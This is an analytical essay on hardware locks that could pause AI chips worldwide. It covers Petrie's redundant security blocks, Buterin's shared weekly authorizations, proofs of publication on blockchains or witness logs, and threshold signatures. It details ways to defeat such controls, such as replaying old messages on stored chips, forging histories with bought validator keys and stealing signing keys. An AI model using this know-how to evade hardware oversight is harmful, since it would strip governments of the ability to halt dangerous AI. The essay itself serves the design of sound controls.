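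The amount of data that leaves the chip is a bigger practical problem. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes. A 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes long, so 10 kilobytes holds nonces for about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. At that size, a data centre with 50,000 chips would have to send out 8 gigabytes at every renewal. Petrie acknowledges that owners may worry about leaks, especially if they keep their machines off the internet. Since nonces are random, a security officer couldn't tell from the file whether it also contained stolen data.

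Renewing a million chips once a week would take 10 billion licences, or about 16,500 signatures every second. If three bodies signed separately, each would have to produce that many. Buterin's scheme needs only one message a week from each body, but that shared message can't include nonces, so his proposal and Petrie's main design can't be combined without changes. The signers could save work by signing one summary of all the nonces on a chip, but each block would then need extra circuitry to check that the summary included its nonce.

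### Why many locks favour the defender

In computer security, the attacker usually has the advantage because they need to succeed only once. Petrie argues that his design reverses this. An attacker who gets past one block gains almost nothing, because thousands of others are still locked and any damage to the circuits around them could ruin the chip.

An attacker who can defeat a block without causing damage 99.9 percent of the time would nearly always get past a single lock. The chance of defeating 10,000 blocks in a row is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Petrie is inconsistent about how many blocks an attacker would have to defeat, saying every block in one place and the majority in another. The number depends on whether a program could run using only the unlocked parts of the chip. He wants auditors to check the layout to confirm that every path through the chip passes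 several blocks.

This calculation assumes that the attacker must start again with each block. Redundancy doesn't protect against a failure that all the blocks share, such as a mistake in their design, a weakness in the signature algorithm or the theft of the signing key. Besides requiring several signers, Petrie suggests limiting the damage from a theft by giving different batches of chips different keys. But the public key is part of the wiring, so a new key requires a change to the masks, the stencils that a factory uses to print circuits. If someone steals a key, the chips that depend on it can't switch to another.

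The fixed key does solve one problem with the firmware design, because the manufacturer can't replace the signers with an update once the chips have left the factory.

### Several kinds of block

An ECDSA block holds only the public key, so it contains no secret for an attacker to extract. However, a powerful enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. It is also hard to verify that a random-number generator is random. Petrie therefore wants each chip to contain several kinds of block, so that an attacker can't unlock all of them with a single discovery.

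Some blocks would use other public-key algorithms, including ones that resist quantum computers. Others would make each nonce from the block's identity number and a counter instead of random numbers. The counter would use up one fuse per licence, so 2,000 fuses would cover five years of daily licences.

Another kind of block would share a secret 256-bit key with the signers. An attacker might extract the key, so every block would need a different one. If a million chips each had 1,000 of these blocks, the signers would have to keep a billion keys, about 32 gigabytes, without leaking or losing any. Sharing keys would also make it harder to divide control, because anyone with a copy of the keys could issue licences for those blocks. Three independent bodies would each need their own set of keys.

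The last kind uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the signers a copy. The nonce specifies 50 of those bits, and a valid licence must contain them. Petrie expects a block to use about 100 licences in five years, roughly one a month plus some for restarts. These would reveal at most half of the secret. He estimates that an attacker would then need about a year of guessing to forge a licence. This kind is much weaker than the others, but it would still work if someone broke the mathematics they rely on.

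Mixing different kinds of block gives the signers more to manage. A chip that needs every kind in order to work will stop permanently if the signers lose the keys to any one kind.

### Which attackers it could stop

Petrie's designs are mainly meant to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion and expert engineers from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. He would also like the lock to withstand a government that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession.

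Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid costs would mostly look for flaws in the software and the licence rules, and existing security features can largely deal with such attacks. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack some chips physically. Governments have laboratories that can examine and alter individual circuits, but Ansari doubts that even they could do this to thousands of chips. Petrie's numbers support this doubt. Ten thousand chips with 10,000 blocks each would have 100 million blocks, and a laboratory that defeated one every second would need more than three years to defeat them all.

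A hidden weakness is a more serious threat, because one added during design or manufacture would be in every chip. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and then taking apart a sample of finished chips to see whether they match it. For an international scheme, rival governments would all have to trust the auditors, and manufacturers would have to show the auditors designs they normally keep secret.

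Ansari concludes that a lock can be breakable as long as defeating it costs companies and private groups more than obeying it, and inspectors can find the evidence if a government tampers with its own chips. Nuclear inspections work on a similar principle. Ansari's standard is reasonable for a treaty that lasts decades, but less suitable for a pause of one or two years, when a government might not mind getting caught if its chips were running in the meantime.

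Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make a similar distinction. They write that evidence of tampering is enough for verifying what chips have done, but that hardware meant to guarantee what chips will do should permanently disable itself before an attacker gets through. They are describing a separate security processor in a protective enclosure, which Ansari considers easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, although it creates a single point of failure. Petrie lists enclosures as a possible addition to his own design. But false alarms are very expensive if they make a chip destroy itself, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips.

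### When a lawful chip stops

The redundancy that makes the lock harder to defeat also makes accidental failures more likely. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly stopping in a given week, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have a 1 percent chance of failing that week. A data centre with 50,000 chips would then lose about 500 every week. To keep the losses to one chip a week, the risk for each block would have to be about 1 in 500 million. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop lawful work, and expects manufacturers to prevent this with the methods they use for other ready-made circuits in a chip. These methods may well be good enough, but confirming that would require tests on real chips.

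A lock that only slowed the chip down would make such faults less harmful. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) call a full shutdown too drastic because it also stops harmless programs. They and their colleagues at Princeton simulated a chip similar to Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, and restricted the resources it uses to access its own fast memory. Cutting one of these resources to an eighth slowed AI calculations by up to 80 percent. Six other programs, including scientific and graphics software, mostly slowed much less. The restrictions needed fewer than about 10,000 additional one-bit storage circuits.

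If an expired licence triggered restrictions like these, a hospital could keep using its other software while its AI ran slowly. But an 80 percent cut is less than the 90 to 99 percent that Buterin wants. Combining several restrictions can slow the chip further, although most combinations add less than their separate effects would suggest. The simulations covered only running finished models, so they don't show how much training would slow down. Because Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, their design would still need something like Petrie's blocks to protect it from the chip's owner.

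### Prototypes and manufacturers

Nobody has made a chip with Petrie's security blocks, though his Oxford profile lists building such switches among his current projects.

The nearest thing to a prototype is a Princeton undergraduate thesis from April 2026, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani designed a kill switch in the code that engineers use to specify circuits, and verified that it worked in two graphics-processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The thesis is good evidence that a circuit for checking commands can be small and fast. The security circuit would take up less than a millionth of a processor's area and would need about 1,376 clock cycles to check a command, which is less than a millionth of a second at the H100's speed.

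Unlike Petrie's design, Forzani's switch stores a secret key on the chip, which an attacker could steal. It also acts only when a command arrives, so the chip keeps running if someone blocks the command. Forzani tried to prevent this by hiding commands in ordinary-looking sentences that the AI would process, but found that statistical analysis could identify those sentences. Petrie's design doesn't need such a command because the chip's allowance runs out on its own.

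Petrie's blocks would take years to reach data centres. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build new security hardware into all the leading AI chips. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work began in December 2026, locked chips would replace older ones in frontier AI between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. By then, frontier developers may need fewer chips for the same result, which would keep the older ones useful for longer.

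That schedule starts only when a manufacturer agrees to do the work, and Nvidia, the most important one, is opposed. In August 2025, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* said Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The post lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the equipment that uses the company's processors, and calls built-in switches a gift to hackers.

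Part of Nvidia's objection doesn't apply to Petrie's designs. Nvidia objects to controls that could disable a chip without its user's knowledge or consent, but people who bought a licensed chip would know about the licence. A rule for data-centre chips could also exempt most of the equipment on Nvidia's list. But the point about hackers does apply, because however many blocks a chip contains, they all depend on a few keys kept somewhere else, which hackers could attack.

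Petrie hoped that manufacturers would accept a lock in return for permission to sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. That would appeal to Nvidia only if the new sales were worth more than those it lost to buyers who didn't want a lock. Otherwise governments would have to require the blocks by law. Nvidia doesn't object to every kind of hardware stop. In September 2026, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) reported that Nvidia's new Sentry system can isolate an AI agent within milliseconds if it crosses a security boundary. Unlike Sentry, which responds to misbehaving software, Petrie's blocks would stop a chip when its licence ran out, even if nothing had gone wrong.

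## Authorizing every chip or none: shared messages and proof of publication

Each of Petrie's licences is issued for a nonce from one block on one chip, so the signers can renew one customer's chips and let another customer's stop working. Buterin wants to take that choice away from the signers, so the message they sign in his scheme doesn't identify a particular chip.

Suppose the three bodies sign the words "week 200". A chip that receives the message checks that the signatures match the public keys it holds and that the week number is higher than the last one it used. Neither check involves the chip's identity, owner or location, so a message that authorizes one chip will also authorize any other with the same keys and the same last number. The message and its signatures take up a few hundred bytes, which anyone can copy for free. To shut out one data centre, the signers would have to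 stop every other operator from passing on a copy.

An all-or-nothing scheme works only if all chips hold the same keys, so it can't follow Petrie's suggestion of giving each batch its own key to limit the damage from a theft. With separate keys, the signers could renew one batch and let another lapse. If a manufacturer had shipped most of a batch to one country, the signers could switch off that country's chips.

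### Messages that only some people receive

So far, nothing forces the signers to publish what they sign. During a pause, they could give the message for week 201 to a favoured military data centre and tell everyone else that it doesn't exist. All three signers would have to take part, or someone would have to steal all three keys. The data centre's staff would also have to keep the message secret, because one leak would restart everyone else's chips. A small, disciplined team could probably keep it secret for a year or two.

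*d/acc* mentions an optional remedy, a proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain. If chips reject any message without this proof, the signers can't authorize one data centre without publishing the same message where everyone can copy it. To run a chip in secret, someone would then have to corrupt the publication check as well as the signers.

### How a chip could check publication

The chip can't access the blockchain directly. All its data comes through its owner, who may be lying, so it needs evidence that the owner can't forge.

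A blockchain collects new entries into blocks, each with a short header that summarizes its contents. The summary relies on a hash, a formula that turns any file into a short code so that nobody can find two files with the same code. A computer hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and continues until one code is left, called the root, which goes in the header. To show that the signers' message is in the block, the owner gives the chip the message and an inclusion proof, which consists of the neighbouring code at each step. The chip repeats the hashing and compares its result with the root. For a billion entries, the proof needs only 30 codes, less than a kilobyte.

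The chip must also verify that the header is genuine. A light client is a program that checks headers without storing the whole blockchain. *Applications Of Zero-Knowledge Proofs On Bitcoin* (2025) explains that Bitcoin's original light client downloads every 80-byte header and checks that miners did the required computing work for each. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so a week of headers takes up about 80 kilobytes.

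Ethereum relies on validators, who put down a deposit and vote on new blocks. According to *EIP-8390*, a draft change to Ethereum's rules (Lion, 2026), Ethereum's light clients trust a committee of 512 validators, drawn from 901,505 and replaced about every 27 hours. Light clients accept a header once two thirds of the committee have signed it, so 342 dishonest members could vouch for a block that doesn't exist. Ethereum's rules set no penalty for this. Those members might also take control of later committees, according to *EIP-7657* (Kissling, 2024). Because the committee is drawn at random, an attacker would normally need to control close to two thirds of all validators to get such a majority, unless they bribed or hacked committee members after the draw.

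The chip also has to follow every change of committee. Each new committee has 512 public keys of 48 bytes, or about 25 kilobytes, so the chip has to receive about 150 kilobytes a week. A chip that had been switched off for a year would have to receive about 320 changes, or 8 megabytes.

A large computer can run the light client's checks and produce a succinct proof that they all succeeded, so that the chip checks only the proof. Each new proof can also cover the previous one, so the latest proof covers the whole history. *Guppy* (Danezis, Maram and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that maintains a tree of about a billion entries, handles thousands of updates a second and adds a delay of two to four seconds. The user's device must still check the validators' signature on the latest header, which requires their current keys. These keys change about once a day, and Danezis and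 colleagues think it reasonable to expect devices to know them. That is a reasonable expectation for a phone, but a chip that has been in storage for a year would have outdated keys.

Lion describes a proof that avoids this problem. It covers the votes of all the validators instead of a sample, and a device can check it in milliseconds without knowing their keys. A single graphics processor can produce one within the 6.4 minutes of an Ethereum voting round.

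These proofs, known as zero-knowledge proofs, let the chip do a short check in place of a long one. The Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, says that a related kind of proof takes about the same time to check even when the block is ten times as large. The chip doesn't need the proofs to keep anything secret, because the message, the signatures and the headers are all public.

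### How large the proofs are

*Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) sets the Ethereum Foundation's size targets for proofs that a whole block follows the rules at no more than 600 kibibytes by May 2026 and 300 by the end of that year. A proof of publication has less to cover and might be smaller. At 300 kibibytes, though, it would be about twice the size of a week's committee changes, so a chip in regular use would save no data. Chips that had been off for months would save data, and all chips would benefit from relying on every validator instead of 512.

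Some older kinds of proof take only a few hundred bytes. They usually depend on a trusted setup, a procedure that creates a secret the organizers must destroy, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) ruled out wrapping its proofs in a smaller proof of this kind. These proofs also rely on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break.

A data centre could easily handle 300 kibibytes a week, but storing that much in Petrie's security blocks would be difficult, because it takes about 15 million transistors of ordinary on-chip memory. If each of 10,000 blocks had to hold the whole proof, together they would need 147 billion transistors, nearly twice as many as a whole H100 has. Blocks could process the proof in pieces, but the circuit would still be much larger than one that checks a signature. A designer would probably put a single proof-checker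 on the chip and have it send its result to the blocks, which would bring back the single point of failure that Petrie's design avoids. An attacker who defeated that checker would still need the three signatures, so the damage would be limited to secret authorizations.

### New ways for every chip to stop

Checking publication on a blockchain makes the chips depend on the people who run it. Lion's draft, from August 2026, would abolish Ethereum's 512-member committee, and Lion acknowledges that this would break every light client that relies on it. If AI chips had the committee check built into their circuits, they would all stop within about a week of the change, even if all three bodies kept signing. This would give Ethereum's developers an unintended veto over the world's AI hardware. Someone would also have to produce the proofs that replace the committee, and the draft offers no reward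 for doing so.

Ethereum's developers also plan to replace the validators' present signatures, which a quantum computer could completely break, according to Coratger, Wambsgans and colleagues in *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry for Ethereum Validators*. Validators would be able to register new keys first, and the signatures would change several upgrades later. A chip would have to verify both the old and the new signatures.

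Proofs built from hashes should resist quantum computers, but their security is less certain than their designers once thought. Kadianakis reports that mathematicians have disproved some of the conjectures behind them, so a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have 80, and attacking it would take about a million times less work. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), systems now in use reach their full 128-bit target only if other conjectures, still unproved, are true.

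The three bodies' own signatures could become unsafe too. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed a new threat to encryption algorithms in current use, but didn't identify them. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to and that organizations need to keep pace. A signature check in firmware can be updated, unlike one fixed in silicon, but whoever controls the updates can also remove the check.

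Finally, the blockchain might stop finalizing blocks. Sutton, an Ethereum developer, points out that light clients could have trouble if this lasts a day. A weekly permission leaves time to recover from a short failure, as long as operators don't wait until the last day to renew. But validators with more than a third of the deposits could prevent finalization for longer, so an attacker who wanted to stop every AI chip could target the validators instead of the three bodies.

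### Logs and witnesses

Transparency logs can also prove publication, without a blockchain. These are public lists that operators may add to but not alter, and web browsers already use them. Chrome, for example, accepts a website's security certificate only if it comes with signed receipts from such logs. A website's owner can then search the logs for certificates that someone else obtained in the site's name.

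A receipt is small and easy to check, but it is only the log operator's promise to publish, normally within a day. If the operator breaks that promise, browser makers can stop trusting the log, but that would be too late for a pause because the favoured data centre would already have been running. A dishonest operator could also show the chip one list and the public another.

Independent witnesses make this harder. Each witness keeps its own copy of the log's latest summary and signs a new one only if the log has added entries without changing old ones. Witnesses for an AI pause would also have to confirm that the public could download the message. Universities, newspapers and standards bodies in different countries might serve as witnesses.

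| Evidence of publication | Approximate data per week | Who could fake it | What could stop every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt from one log | Under 1 kilobyte | The log's operator | The operator refuses or fails |
| Signatures from 9 of 15 witnesses | 600 bytes | Any nine witnesses | Any seven witnesses refuse or lose their keys |
| Ethereum's committee | 150 kilobytes | 342 of 512 members | The blockchain halts or changes its rules |
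| Proof covering all validators | Up to 300 kibibytes, if it meets the Foundation's target | Two thirds of validators, or anyone who can break the proof system | The blockchain halts, or nobody makes the proofs |

Witnesses look like the better choice for a circuit that has to work unchanged for years. Petrie's blocks already check signatures and could check nine more. The political weakness is that someone has to choose the fifteen witnesses, and the governments that choose the signers might choose the witnesses too. Governments would find it harder to fill a blockchain like Ethereum with their allies, because anyone with a deposit can become a validator.

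### Old messages and trusted clocks

A proof that the signers published a message doesn't show that they published it recently. Neither Buterin nor Petrie discusses the conflict this creates, so the argument here is an inference from their designs.

Nonces guarantee that an authorization is fresh, but they let the signers choose which chips to authorize. A shared message removes that choice, but a chip can't distinguish a new message from an old one it hasn't used. If the chip stores only the week number of the last message it used, it will accept any message with a higher number.

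Suppose an owner puts a chip into storage after week 100. The signers keep publishing until week 200 and then begin a pause. The owner takes the chip out and loads the message for week 101, then week 102, and so on. Every message is genuine, public and numbered higher than the last, so the chip runs for 100 weeks, nearly all of a two-year pause. A chip can run during a pause for as many weeks as it has previously skipped. A government that kept 100,000 chips in a warehouse for a year could use them for a year after everyone else had stopped. A new chip made in week 200 could run even longer, using all 200 messages, unless the factory sets it to the current week number. Publication makes this easier because a blockchain preserves the old messages for anyone to download.

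A chip with a clock could reject the message for week 101 because it is now week 201. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough, since it drifts by only about ten minutes a year. But the clock needs a battery to keep running while the chip is in storage, and the owner must not be able to slow it, stop it or set it back. When the battery dies, the chip must either stop working permanently or get the time from a trusted source. If that source is the signers, they regain the power to choose among chips.

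A blockchain might supply the time instead. Each chip would generate a nonce, and the data centre would hash all its nonces into one code and post that code on the blockchain. Once the code appeared in a block, the owner would give the chip the block's header and an inclusion proof. Nobody could have known the nonce before the chip generated it, so the chip could treat the block as new and read the date from its header. It would then accept only the shared message for that week. The signers would never see the nonces, and the validators would see only a code that could have come from anyone.

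This would combine freshness with all-or-nothing control, but a chip that has been in storage could be deceived by a false history. A chip stored since week 100, for example, has a record of only that week's validators. Some of them will have left and withdrawn their deposits, so they would have no deposit to lose by selling their old keys. A buyer with enough of those keys could build a history that starts in week 100, includes the chip's new nonce and carries any dates the buyer chooses. Designers could limit the damage by making chips expire after several months without a renewal, but this would also disable some lawful spares.

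### What a shared message can't do

All-or-nothing control applies only to chips that have the lock. In *Part III* of a series on a more flexible chip lock, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider the risk that governments secretly make powerful chips without the required hardware or stockpile older ones. To prevent this, they propose a registry of factories, chips and data centres, with cameras and representatives of rival blocs at each production site. Inspectors would also examine about one finished device in a thousand. They would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one tampered device if there were 1,000, and an over 99.99 percent chance if there were 10,000. But sampling can't detect chips from a factory the inspectors don't know about.

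The signers also can't punish a violator individually. If they found that one country was making chips without locks, they could respond only by stopping everyone's locked chips, which would put the violator further ahead. Other governments would have to use sanctions or other ordinary forms of pressure. The signers can't exempt hospitals from a shutdown either. Regulators could let hospitals buy unlocked chips, but other buyers would soon look for ways to qualify for the same exception.

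In return, the signers can't use a shutdown to favour their friends. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many governments won't accept a system that gives someone else such leverage over them. A shared message removes the most tempting kind of leverage, the power to threaten one country while other countries' chips keep running, because any government that pushed a signer into stopping the chips would also stop its own.

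This restrains a country with few locked chips much less, and it could cause a worldwide shutdown by influencing a single signer. Authorizing every chip or none therefore protects countries from selective threats but does little to stop someone who wants to shut down every chip.

Honest signers would also be slow to act, because they can only stop every chip or none. The first signs of a dangerous AI will probably be ambiguous, while stopping hospitals, banks and research laboratories would do immediate and certain harm. As the world relies more on AI, signers will want stronger evidence before they withhold a signature, and governments will put more pressure on them to resume. Some reluctance suits Buterin's purpose, since he wants a switch for emergencies, but the switch won't gain any time if signers are too afraid to use it. They could also hardly rehearse a shutdown of the world's AI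 hardware.

The shared message could carry a speed limit as well as a week number, for example "week 200, half speed", to give signers a less drastic option than withholding authorization. It would still treat every chip alike, and the signers could begin with a mild slowdown while they looked into a warning. They could also test the system for an hour without doing much damage. However, the lock would be more complicated, and signers would find it easier to interfere for minor reasons.

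### Proofs about a training run

Zero-knowledge proofs could also keep the details of training runs secret if signers approve each run, as in the plan Sastry and colleagues described. A developer might prove that a run stayed under a limit on computation or excluded forbidden data without revealing anything else about it.

Present methods are far from able to prove that a developer carried out an entire training run correctly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference (running a finished model), because it lasts a long time, often involves randomness and builds each step on the one before. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports proving times for a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small addition to an existing model. For models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers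 in a model), proving one step took two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a three-month training run on the same chips would take 250 years.

Specialized hardware should reduce this overhead, although designers have barely begun to build it for AI. Of the 20 accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had results for a machine-learning task, all with a type of network used mainly for images. Developers could also reduce the overhead by proving only a random sample of steps. Proving one step in 100,000 would add about 1 percent to the computation for a run, but a developer who broke the rules in only a few steps would probably go undetected.

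Proofs about inference have advanced faster. *Beyond Training* (2026), published in September, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and put their cost for frontier models orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable. Two months later, Xia and colleagues listed a result from a vendor, Attestable, which proved 53 tokens (short pieces of text) a second from a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. Frontier models are larger, but the September findings may soon be out of date.

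*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audits the result of training instead of the process, using the kind of proof that takes less computation. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text or refuses harmful requests. The developer then publishes a short code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the developer runs the model on the texts and proves that the score is correct.

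Liang and colleagues estimate that generating the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The auditor can check it in under half a second. Proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 mebibytes, which is small enough for an auditor's computer but far too large for a lock on a chip. These times are sums of separate measurements of the model's main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof would probably take somewhat longer. But the proving time doesn't grow with the length of the training run, and signers could ask for a new audit before each weekly renewal.

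However, the audit proves only a score for the model that the developer submitted, not that the chips are training that model. A developer could submit a harmless model every week while training a dangerous one. To detect this, signers need evidence from the chips themselves. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which chips regularly save snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors collect records from a sample of chips and check them on computers that both sides trust. This avoids the heavy computation of zero-knowledge proofs, but the inspectors have to trust the chips to record their work honestly. Signers who rely on a lock in every chip already trust the hardware to about the same degree.

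## Threshold signatures: one authorization from several signers

A chip must verify that enough signers approved, whether they review every training run or publish one message a week for all chips. With a threshold signature, the chip checks only one signature, which the signers produce together from their shares of one private key.

A service called drand, run by a consortium of organizations described in Cloudflare's *League of Entropy*, already does this. Every few seconds, the members jointly sign a counter, called the round number, and turn the signature into a random number that anyone can use. Buterin's weekly message could be almost the same, with a joint signature on a week number.

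### Splitting a key into shares

Two points fix a straight line, but a single point doesn't. Shamir's secret sharing, which drand's *Cryptography* sets out, uses this to split a secret among three people so that any two can recover it. The secret is the height of a line at zero, and each person gets the height at another position. All sums use remainders after division by a prime number. Real systems use a prime with about 77 digits, but 11 is enough for an example. If the secret is 7 and the slope is 3, the line is

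f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

Signer 1 gets 10. Signer 2 gets 13, which leaves a remainder of 2, and signer 3 gets 16, which leaves 5.

Suppose signers 1 and 3 want to recover the secret. They multiply each share by a weight that depends only on which signers are present, and add the results. On an ordinary graph, extending the line back to zero takes 3/2 of the first height minus 1/2 of the second. Modulo 11, one half is 6, because 2 × 6 leaves a remainder of 1. The weights therefore become 7 and 5:

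7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves a remainder of 7.

Signer 1 alone learns nothing about the secret from its share of 10, because for each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope would have produced that share. A rule that requires more signers uses a curve instead of a line. For example, a 5-of-7 rule hides the secret in a curve with terms up to x⁴, because it takes exactly five points to determine such a curve.

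### Signing without assembling the key

The signers could bring their shares to one computer, rebuild the key and sign with it, but whoever controlled that computer could copy the key. BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, let them sign without rebuilding the key. A hash turns the message into a point H on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together. The signature is H multiplied by the private key. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but no ordinary computer can recover the number from the result.

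Signer 1 multiplies H by its share and publishes 10H. Signer 3 publishes 5H. Anyone can then combine these partial signatures using the same weights as before:

7 × 10H + 5 × 5H = 95H = 7H.

The last step holds because the points in the toy example repeat after every 11 additions. The result is the same signature that the key 7 would have made, although nobody has assembled that key. The public key is 7G, where G is a fixed point that everyone knows. The chip uses a formula called a pairing to check that H and G were multiplied by the same hidden number. In drand's most compact version, the signature is 48 bytes and the public key is 96 bytes.

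Each drand member signs independently and broadcasts its partial signature. A computer that has enough of these can combine them into the full signature. Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet* describes beacons that produce a full signature every three seconds, or about 200,000 times a week, one of them using partial signatures from 8 of 14 members. The cryptography could therefore keep up with one authorization a week. drand's status page showed no downtime on the main network in the 90 days to 28 February 2026. But the members' computers sign automatically, and international bodies that had to decide each week whether to sign might be much less reliable.

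After a pause, chip signers should resume with the current week and leave the missed weeks unsigned. According to drand's *Concepts*, the drand network stops if too few members sign, and when enough of them return it quickly produces all the rounds it missed. If chip signers did the same after a pause from week 200 to week 299, they would release 100 unused authorizations, which the owners of stored chips could use during the next pause.

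### Creating and replacing the shares

Whoever chose the line in the example would know the key. Distributed key generation avoids this by having each signer secretly choose its own line and send every other signer that line's height at the recipient's position. Suppose the three lines are 2 + x, 4 + 5x and 1 + 8x. Their sum is 7 + 14x, or 7 + 3x modulo 11, so the key is 7, but no single signer has seen it. Signer 1 adds its own value, 3, to the 9 it receives from each of the others. The total is 21, so its share is 10 modulo 11.

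A dishonest signer might send values that don't lie on one line. So each signer also publishes the two numbers that define its line, each multiplied by a fixed point. This hides the numbers but lets the other signers check the shares they received. Anyone who received a bad share complains publicly, and the sender must then reveal the correct one or be excluded from contributing to the key.

The signers can also refresh their shares without changing the key. If they jointly add 4x to the line, it becomes 7 + 7x, and the shares become 3, 10 and 6. A thief who stole signer 1's old share and signer 3's new one would calculate 7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 1 instead of the key, 7. To get the key, the thief must steal enough shares between two refreshes.

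A related procedure, resharing, moves the key to a different group. drand relaunched its main network in July 2020 with nine nodes, five of which had to sign (drand, 2020). drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020) records a December attempt to go from 18 nodes to 22, with a threshold of 12. A bug stopped the attempt, but the old group kept signing, and a second attempt succeeded a week later. The consortium planned a resharing ceremony for every quarter of 2026, according to League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*.

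Resharing is especially useful when the public key is part of a chip's wiring. If an international body that held a share closed down, the other signers could give shares to its successor, and chips already in use would accept the new group's signatures. But the old shares would still produce valid signatures, so under a 2-of-3 rule, two former signers who had secretly kept theirs could authorize chips forever, and nobody can prove that a body has deleted every copy.

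The same flexibility lets any two of the three signers change the signing rule by resharing the key between themselves and leaving the third out. The chip would not detect the change, because it stores only the public key.

### FROST and ordinary signatures

A pairing takes more arithmetic than an ordinary signature check, so a BLS circuit would be larger than the one in Petrie's blocks. FROST, a threshold version of Schnorr signatures, avoids pairings. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, an informational document known as RFC 9591.

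A lone Schnorr signer picks a one-time secret k and publishes kG. It then hashes kG, the public key and the message to get a number c, and completes the signature with

z = k + c × private key.

In the first round of FROST, each signer publishes points that conceal fresh one-time secrets. In the second round, each signer uses its secrets and its weighted key share to calculate a piece of the signature value z, and a coordinator adds the pieces. The chip receives a normal Schnorr signature.

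This simplifies the chip but makes the signers' work harder. A signer that used the same one-time secrets for several messages could reveal its key share. The calculation also depends on who takes part, so if one signer drops out after the first round, the rest have to start again. With BLS, signers can sign days apart without contacting each other, which would suit slow institutions better.

Petrie's blocks check ECDSA signatures. Researchers have built threshold versions of ECDSA too, although its formula is harder to divide among signers. The blocks could therefore accept a single authorization from several signers without changes to their circuits.

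### One signature or a list

If each body signs with its own key, the result is a multisignature. For three bodies, a simple list needs about 100 bytes of public keys and 200 bytes of signatures, and a single circuit could check the signatures in turn. A threshold signature therefore saves very little space on the chip. Its main advantage is that the signers can change while the wired-in key stays the same. With a list of wired-in keys, a body's successor would have to take over its private key.

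A list of separate signatures has a political advantage, because the chip can check who signed. Buterin wants at least one of the three bodies to have no military ties. Under his 3-of-3 rule, either method guarantees that this body took part. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the other two could sign without it, and the BLS signature would be the same as if it had taken part. A chip that checks a list could require the non-military body's signature plus one of the others.

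A threshold scheme can give the civilian body the same veto as the list would by dividing the key differently. In the toy example, the civilian body could hold 3 and each of its two partners could hold 4. The civilian body and either partner could then make 7, but the two partners together could not.

Publishing the partial signatures would also show who took part, since anyone can check each one against that signer's public value. But the chip can't require publication, so bodies that wanted to hide their role could release only the combined signature.

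### How often authorization would lapse

Suppose each signer has a 1 percent chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a power cut, a lost device or a missed meeting. Suppose too that the failures are independent. Under a 3-of-3 rule, all three sign in 97.03 percent of weeks. The chance of at least one missed authorization in a year is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 52) ≈ 79 percent.

Under 2-of-3, two signers must fail in the same week, and under 5-of-7, three must.

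| Rule | Chance of at least one lapse a year | Signers needed to forge an authorization | Signers needed to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 79 percent | 3 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 1.5 percent | 2 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 0.2 percent | 5 | 3 |

Under a t-of-n rule, an attacker has to capture t signers to forge an authorization and n − t + 1 to block one. These numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of signers, raising t makes forgery harder but blocking easier. Adding signers can make both harder. By this measure, 5-of-7 is safer than 3-of-3 against forgery, sabotage and accidents, but its organizers would have to find seven independent bodies. If five of them answered to allied governments, those governments could keep the chips running without the other two signers.

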